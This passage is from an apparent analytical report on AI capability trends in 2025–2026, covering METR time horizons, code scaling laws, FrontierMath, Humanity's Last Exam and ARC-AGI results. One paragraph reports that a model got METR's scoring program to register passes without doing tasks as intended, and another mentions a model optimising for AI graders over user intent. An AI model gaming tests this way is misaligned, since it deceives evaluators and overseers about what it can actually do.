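where t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the formula gives one half. Success reaches 80% where (t / H)^k is one quarter, so the 80% time horizon is H divided by 4^(1/k).

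A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon succeeds about half the time across such tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. On METR's tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

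### The values in early 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The first four values below are from that release, and the last two came after a correction METR made in March.

| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
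| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (interval about 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | measured in spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR had wrongly applied regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Correcting the error cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14 and a half hours to about 12. An earlier change to the set of tasks had moved some values even more. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set to 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one.

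The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the fitted curve is shallow. In February, before the correction, its 80% horizon was only 63 minutes, while its 50% horizon was 14.5 hours. Those two points give a slope k of about 0.53, so raising the success rate on 14.5-hour tasks from 50% to 59% would double the horizon. Scoring a few long tasks differently can do that. The bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, about 5 hours, is no higher than the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the intervals alone don't establish that the newer model was better.

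### How fast the horizon doubled

A trend across many models is more reliable than any single estimate. In METR's January data, the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. By these figures, progress was accelerating when the debate about a wall was at its height.

Part of the acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

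The leading models crossed that easy stretch between early 2024, when Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and February 2025. The 89-day figure includes this period, so it may overstate their rate of progress. A fairer measure starts afterward, with the horizon growing from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling about every 113 days. This estimate is rough because it uses two models from one company, but growth at that rate on the harder part of the scale is incompatible with a wall in 2025.

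The human completion times are another weak point, because METR treats them as exact and ignores failed attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

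The trend holds because an error that stretches all the human times by the same factor moves every model up the chart equally and doesn't change the slope. An error that grew with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked for the data to test this. If it did, the long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and the chart understates recent progress.

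### The measure runs out

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the model fails. The January update raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded set "nearly saturated". In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) warned that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete.

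In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. The fitted curve crosses 50% success beyond the task lengths METR can measure reliably, so the data support only a lower bound. The 80% horizon was still within range, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads it off METR's chart as 4 hours. The flat top of the chart after May can't show whether progress had hit a wall, because METR ran out of long tasks while the models were still improving.

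Cheating caused a separate problem in June, when METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the model got the scoring program to register a pass without doing the task as intended. METR got three incompatible values depending on how it counted those runs, and did not consider the figures robust. Counting such a run as a failure may penalise a model that could have done the work honestly, while counting it as a success rewards the model for finding a flaw in the test. When a test set has few long tasks and the curve is shallow, this choice can change the measured time horizon enormously.

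Forecasters filled the gap by converting other scores into time horizons. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a related index from Anthropic to estimate that the best models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These conversions assume that a relationship fitted to shorter tasks also holds for longer ones, and METR's old task set has too few long tasks to check this.

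METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that take people far longer than its earlier ones and tasks with no single right answer. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did much worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

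The split is consistent with RL's dependence on checkable answers, but a low score on a new kind of task shows only how well the models did in November. METR would have to repeat these tasks on later models to show whether, and how quickly, judgment is improving.

### Scaling laws for code

The products compared on SWE-bench and time horizons differ in size, data and training method. To isolate the effect of extra compute on coding, researchers have to train many models the same way and change only the scale, which restricts them to small models.

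Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on public code. The models had between 0.2 and 3.8 billion parameters and saw between 2 and 128 billion tokens. Loss fell smoothly as either quantity grew, with no sign of saturation in that range. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, refitted to code, becomes

L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.4 / N^0.485 + 76.1 / D^0.298

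For ordinary text, the exponent on the number of parameters was 0.34. On text, a model ten times larger therefore has about 54% less of the loss caused by limited model size, compared with about 67% less on code. The exponents on data are almost the same, at 0.298 for code and 0.28 for text.

Code needs far more data per parameter than ordinary text. Luo and colleagues used a fixed 5.36 × 10^21 FLOP to train three models with different balances of size and data. The best had 150 tokens per parameter, while the usual ratio for text, 20, left about 9% more loss above the scaling formula's minimum. They attribute this to repetition in code, which means a model has to train on a lot of it to encounter anything new. Code therefore runs short much sooner than ordinary text. Their filtered corpus of public code held 896 billion tokens, enough at 150 tokens per parameter for a model of only 6 billion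 parameters. Adding ordinary text to the training data helped when compute was scarce but hurt at larger budgets.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Scaling Laws for Code*, ran over 1,000 experiments with up to 14 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, measuring scaling separately for seven programming languages. Python gained the most from larger models and more data, while Rust, which has a stricter syntax, levelled off sooner. SWE-bench consists entirely of Python projects, so it may show larger gains from scale than a benchmark in other languages would. Mixing languages also helped with the shortage of data. A model trained on Java and C# predicted Java about 20% better than one trained on the same Java twice, although mixing mostly made Python predictions slightly worse.

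The papers differ on what to scale. Luo and colleagues found that code benefits from larger models and that adding data is an inefficient way to lower the loss. Yang and colleagues found that more data helps more than a larger model in every language they tested. Their corpora differed, which may explain the conflict, so neither result is a safe guide to training a much larger model.

The small runs also don't show whether loss on code has a floor, because formulas with and without one fit them almost equally well. Luo and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula called Farseer, which has no irreducible loss. Its average error on the 117 runs was 0.82%, against 1.03% for the formula above, which levels off at about 0.22. Farseer predicted the three larger test runs better, but those runs were still more than 50,000 times smaller than the outside estimates for GPT-4.5.

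These experiments also cover only pre-training and measure prediction, so they leave out the RL that probably accounts for much of the gain on SWE-bench. The closest thing to a full-scale test is OpenAI's loss chart, which is broadly consistent with the small-model finding that prediction of code keeps improving with scale.

### Newer tests and the quality of the code

By autumn 2026, developers had moved on to FrontierCode 2.0, FrontierSWE v2 and new versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks. OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 in November included FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that in most of the charts, the top scores of Anthropic's Fable and Opus models are close to those of OpenAI's Sol and Astra, but the OpenAI models cost much less at any given score.

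Similar top scores from two companies at one date don't indicate a wall, because detecting one requires comparing successive models on the same test. A chart of top scores also leaves out progress in lowering the price of a given score. OpenAI selected the charts, so they are better evidence about its pricing than about the limits of the field.

Models were still getting better at well-specified programming in early 2026. None of the main coding measures available then had flattened while it still had room to rise. Gains on SWE-bench Verified slowed as scores neared the limit imposed by its faulty tests, scores on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled, and the time horizon kept doubling until METR ran out of long tasks.

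A narrower doubt remains about whether the models write code that other programmers can maintain. SWE-bench's tests check whether a change works when it is made. They don't measure whether the next engineer can understand it, whether it duplicates code elsewhere in the project, or whether it will make later changes harder. Training on automatic checks does little to encourage these qualities unless the reward includes them. Mowshowitz complains that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

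METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so the people it times are like new hires who don't know the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Figures from inside the laboratories are also lower than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, and Naam estimates that agents can complete 80% of tasks of roughly 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

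To test maintainability, a project's own developers would need to decide whether to accept the model's changes without knowing who wrote them, then record how much repair the code needs over the following months. SWE-bench's tests take minutes to run, so they can score thousands of attempts during training. A check that takes months can't be used that way, which is one reason to expect maintainability to improve more slowly than SWE-bench scores.

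## Mathematics and science from FrontierMath to open problems

Mathematics, like coding, has many problems whose answers a program can check in seconds, so a plateau there would also be strong evidence of a scaling wall. Models had already saturated the MATH and GSM8K benchmarks, so researchers turned to FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI.

### How FrontierMath works

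Mathematicians wrote several hundred problems for FrontierMath and left them unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers from the web. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes four levels of difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Tier 4 opened in July 2025 with 50 problems. Epoch published two of them as samples and tested models on the other 48.

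Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that the model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short function that returns its answer. A program then awards one point or none. This makes scoring easy and objective, but the score doesn't reflect the quality of the reasoning. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, from January 2026, the mathematician Jay Pantone judged models' solutions to two of his problems valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another problem author thought models got his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it.

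Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300 problems, and can see all the questions and all but about 50 of the solutions. Many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know this when they wrote their problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, and admitted that it should have been more open with contributors. OpenAI later commissioned harder problems, and it has the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, while Epoch withholds the other 20.

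OpenAI could have trained on the 28 problems it has, but not on the 20 held out from it. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second, a difference that Epoch did not find statistically significant. If OpenAI had trained on the answers, its models would have done better on the first group, unless the held-out problems are much easier.

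### Tier 4 from 6% to 98%

When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, solving 3 of the 48 problems (6.3%), according to Wolf (2025) in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 solved none. In the autumn GPT-5 Pro solved six, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*.

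GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it* gives 19% for its nearest rival, Gemini 3 Pro, and 17% for the ordinary GPT-5.2. In March GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It solved one problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about and that let it skip much of the work.

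Anthropic was far behind at this point. Its Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that Claude models had long done worse in mathematics than their general ability would predict, and better in software engineering, so the low score was not evidence that AI progress in mathematics had stalled across the field.

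In May, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported 48% for a Google system of AI agents designed to help research mathematicians. Epoch's staff entered the problems so that the developers never saw them. But the system had no token limit, whereas Epoch cuts off ordinary runs at one million tokens.

| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
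| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | 23 of 48 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 (corrected set) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 (corrected set) |

Between July 2025 and March 2026, the odds of a right answer rose ninefold, from 1:15 to 3:5. Some of the increase came from longer runs, since Epoch raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025.

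FrontierMath scores up to May 2026 are not strictly comparable with those from June onward, because the problems changed. In May an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark, and on 12 June Epoch released a corrected version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which 41 are private.

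Nineteen of the original 50 problems were faulty, so the same calculation as for SWE-bench Verified gives a maximum score of about 62%. Scaled to that maximum, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% becomes about 60%, and the co-mathematician's 48% becomes about 77%, close to the roughly 75% that GPT-5.5 scored on the corrected set in June. The adjustment is crude, because some of the errors may not have changed the answer. But it suggests that most of the rise from 48% to 88% came from repairing the test, and that the models of early 2026 were better at mathematics than their published scores implied.

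Fable 5's score also weakens the suspicion about OpenAI's access, because Anthropic had no such access and its model still solved 36 of the 41 problems. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 97.6%. Days later Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

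### FrontierMath Erdős and its 68 open problems

A problem that mathematicians haven't solved can't have its answer in a model's training data, and solving one is useful in itself. But a proposed solution is hard to grade because there is no known answer to compare it with. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes a January 2026 pilot benchmark that tries to get around this by using problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a particular graph or polynomial. Most open problems don't fit this format because they ask for a proof of a general statement.

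*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore asks for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues problems posed or popularised by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still unsolved in August 2026. He picked those that looked hardest and most interesting, and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

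A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can use a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It can prove or disprove the conjecture. A separate program then checks that the submission proves exactly the statement Epoch set and rejects any proof that adds assumptions.

Epoch tested five models, and four of them, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved nothing. A pre-release version of Astra solved two conjectures (3%), which cost $218 and $247. It also disproved a third, known as problem 1, but Epoch didn't count it. Epoch had metered the run at a cheaper model's rates because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, and the disproof actually cost $405.

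Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two up to 2^(n−1) are one example, and the largest is half of 2^n. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets that brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that no such minimum exists, because large enough sets can bring the fraction as close to zero as desired.

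With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. Those attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, and all failed.

The same model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems in the same month. The Erdős problems are harder, but the requirement to write proofs in Lean accounts for some of the gap. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a proof that an OpenAI model had found in May. It took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written out in Lean. A model can find a correct argument for an Erdős problem and still use up its budget before it finishes the formal version.

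Scores near zero or near 100% are poor evidence about a wall because neither can show a trend. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) offers a first sign of movement. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release. But those solutions were produced outside the benchmark's rules, and OpenAI's spending on them is unknown, so they can't be compared with Astra's 3%.

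### What AI companies claimed, and who has checked it

OpenAI's first big claim about open problems was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then its vice president of science, said GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions already in the literature that Bloom's website had missed.

The claims of 2026 have held up better. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved, in an 18-page proof, Erdős's unit distance conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 19 July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture holds that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant always has a polynomial inverse. The counterexample is an explicit set of polynomials, so others can check it by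 direct calculation.

On 1 August OpenAI published results that an early version of Astra had produced on ten problems in mathematics and computer science. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Axios's *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google had also reported advances. At Astra's launch OpenAI added a result on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

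The mathematician Terence Tao listed the weaknesses of such evidence in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarise. Companies announce successes but not failures, so the success rate is unknown. They often leave out the cost and how much guidance human mathematicians gave. It can also be unclear how much of a solution had already been published.

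Adamczewski and Bloom describe a study in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean library. The agent resolved nine, a success rate of 2.5%. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were clearly solved, partly because some of the statements were weaker variants of what Erdős had asked. Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark, since many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. He makes an exception for three, including the unit distance conjecture, which he calls a watershed.

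If a proof compiles in Lean, the argument is almost certainly correct. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). None of the ten August results had been peer-reviewed when SiliconANGLE reported them. Bloom's accounts of Astra's five Erdős solutions are placeholders until specialists write up the solutions properly.

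The amount of unchecked mathematics grew much faster in October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Reviewing them by hand would be slow. The First Proof project tests AI on unpublished problems that mathematicians have already solved in their own research. In its second round, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Reviewing that round's 39 submissions took thirty expert referees, and at that rate 722 manuscripts would need more than 500.

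A Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, reported in November, confirms a known result without adding a new theorem, since Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995. Its value to AI research would come from the supporting theory. If that theory becomes part of Lean's standard library, later proofs can cite it, and fewer of them will need a million lines.

Mathematicians have begun to use these systems. Epoch found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians may also have become more willing to disclose AI use, so the rise in actual use could be smaller. Even an AI that was much better at solving problems would do only part of a mathematician's job, because choosing a good question is often harder than answering it. FrontierMath Erdős doesn't test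 the ability to choose questions, since Erdős had already posed them.

### Science benchmarks and a disputed enzyme

Few questions in the natural sciences have a proof that a program can check. The best-known broad test is Humanity's Last Exam, about 2,500 questions written by specialists across many academic fields, with short, easily marked answers. Scores depend heavily on whether the model can use tools such as web search. Fable 5 scored 53% in June when Artificial Analysis tested it without tools, while OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists it at 63.8% with tools.

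| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 22.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 64.6% |

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools hardly moved between June and September, which looked like a plateau even though models were still getting a third of the questions wrong. On 10 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that it scored 74.2%. The site compared this with the 57.2% Astra scored with tools, but did not specify whether Fable 5.2 had tools. If it did, it made about a quarter fewer errors than Fable 5.1. If it didn't, the gain is larger, because the score should be compared with Fable 5's 53% without tools.

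Scores rose much faster on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific computing tasks carried out on a command line. Anthropic's score went from 21.4% to 52.6% between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, and OpenAI's from 22.4% to 64.6% between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The odds of success rose about fourfold for Anthropic and sixfold for OpenAI.

OpenAI's gains in biology and medicine were smaller. Between Sol and Astra, its score rose from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, from 47.4% to 49.3% on an internal test of medicinal chemistry, and from 32.3% to 37.1% on GeneBench Pro. All three scores leave plenty of room for improvement. LifeSciBench comes closest to having stalled among the benchmarks in these data, but the comparison covers only two models from one company, and faulty questions may be holding the score down, as they did on FrontierMath. RL's need for checkable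 answers may explain why these gains were smaller than those on Terminal-Bench-Science.

Credit for laboratory discoveries is even harder to assign. On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

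Both accounts could be true, because Claude may have helped with a discovery that the group had mostly made already. The disagreement is over how much Claude added to what the researchers had told it. Tao described the same problem with human guidance and earlier work. The full record of the conversations and the group's dated notes would help resolve the disagreement, but a laboratory test of the enzymes wouldn't. Until both records are public, the case is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries in biology by itself.

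### The view from early 2026

The strongest evidence for a ceiling in mathematics at the start of 2026 was Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025. It pooled many runs of several models on the lower three tiers and found that at least one run had solved 57% of the problems. Further runs were adding little, and 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Epoch estimated that the models of the day would stay below 70% however many times they were run.

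That limit applied to existing models, and newer ones passed it. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on those tiers in a single run in March, and Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version in June. Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 original problems in those tiers, so errors in the benchmark probably caused part of the apparent limit. Nobody outside Epoch could have known this in early 2026, because the warning about widespread errors came in May.

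Sceptics had a better argument in March, when GPT-5.4 Pro attempted Epoch's collection of open problems and solved none. The data were consistent with models approaching a limit at problems that humans already knew how to solve. However, Epoch had written in January that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved, and the unit distance result came two months after GPT-5.4 Pro's failure.

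Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 showed no sign of a wall. The best score doubled from 19% to 38% between late 2025 and March 2026, with most of the problems still unsolved. Reasonable doubts at that time were about original research and the laboratory sciences, where controlled tests barely existed.

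## Algorithmic puzzles, programming contests and algorithm design

Models train heavily on coding and mathematics, so a sceptic can attribute their rising scores to practice. In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now known as ARC-AGI-1), a test designed so that practice would help as little as possible.

### How the ARC puzzles work

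Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, each an input and its output, followed by one input with no output. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid, with every cell correct. In one puzzle, the inputs contain green lines on a black background. The outputs are the same, except that any black area enclosed by green has turned yellow.

Chollet argued that skill at a known task reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Every ARC puzzle therefore has its own rule, so memorising one rule helps little with the next. Solving a puzzle takes only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

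For about five years, bigger pre-training runs did little to raise scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark, but reasoning models did raise them. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at a cost of $200 a puzzle, and 88% at over $1,000 a puzzle, according to a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

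### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the grid format but has harder rules, often several in one puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 (standard harness) |
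|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 84.6% | – |
| March 2026 | best model at launch | – | 0.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 62.7% |

The ARC-AGI-2 scores show no plateau. Between February and July 2026 the best score rose by only six points, but the error rate fell by more than a third, from 15.4% to 9.6%. Astra's 95%, listed in AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI* (2026), a site that collects published scores, roughly halved the remaining errors.

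It is less clear what the models had learned. A laboratory can generate any number of ARC-style grids with checkable answers, which suits RL well, so some of the rise may come from practice at the format. The forum post inferred a "major breakthrough" from Gemini's jump in November 2025, but targeted training could produce the same jump. The ARC-AGI-3 results give the sceptical reading some support. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, so whatever it had learned from the grids didn't carry over to the games.

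The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 lasted only a few months. A near-zero score at launch is weak evidence of a wall, because the designers of a new version look for tasks that people can do and current models fail. How long the score stays low matters more. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 90.4% in 14 months, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. Both gains multiplied the odds of success by roughly 300, but the comparison is rough because ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how many moves the model needs.

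### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and retry rules. An ARC-AGI-3 game can run to hundreds of moves, so the score depends heavily on what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

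Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapter. The adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points above its best standard score.

The 62.7% score is the one to compare with other models, because ARC Prize also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 on the standard harness. OpenAI's announcement said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from two different tests, and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

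Older models also improve with a better harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness. Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compress the conversation. With those settings Sol scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder. If that was triple the earlier score, Sol had started near 13%, well above its official 7.8%, so OpenAI probably used different games from the leaderboard's. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for AI agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. The vendor was measuring its own product, but the result suggests that July's models could close much of the remaining gap to 100%.

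The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% therefore came from better models, because the harness stayed the same, and the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% came from the harness. Only the first rise is evidence about a scaling wall. The 99.9% figure still matters to customers, who will normally use a model with its memory features switched on. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings create "a potential parity issue", which he accepts as long as the settings and costs are clear.

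ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they won. In a comparison with about 500 members of the public, Astra on the adapter used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. But its cheapest run cost $17,332. Even if that run had covered all 135 games in the benchmark, each would have cost $128, about seven times what ARC Prize paid a person for a solved game. ARC Prize declines to call Astra a general intelligence because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

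### Programming contests

Programming contests also set short, unfamiliar problems, though the format has decades of published examples. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for university teams, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, while the best student team solved 11. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, including one that no student team solved, which was enough for a gold medal.

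LiveCodeBench Pro collects problems of this kind and rates models on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rank players. At its launch in June 2025, no model solved any of its hardest problems without outside tools. Google reported a rating of 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Under the Elo formula, a player with this 448-point lead should win about 93% of the time. Elo ratings have no maximum. Models were improving quickly at contest programming by this measure in early 2026.

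Contest problems are easier than research partly because entrants know that a good algorithm exists. The organisers already have a solution that runs within the time limit. An engineer trying to speed up a program that experts have already tuned doesn't know whether a faster version is possible.

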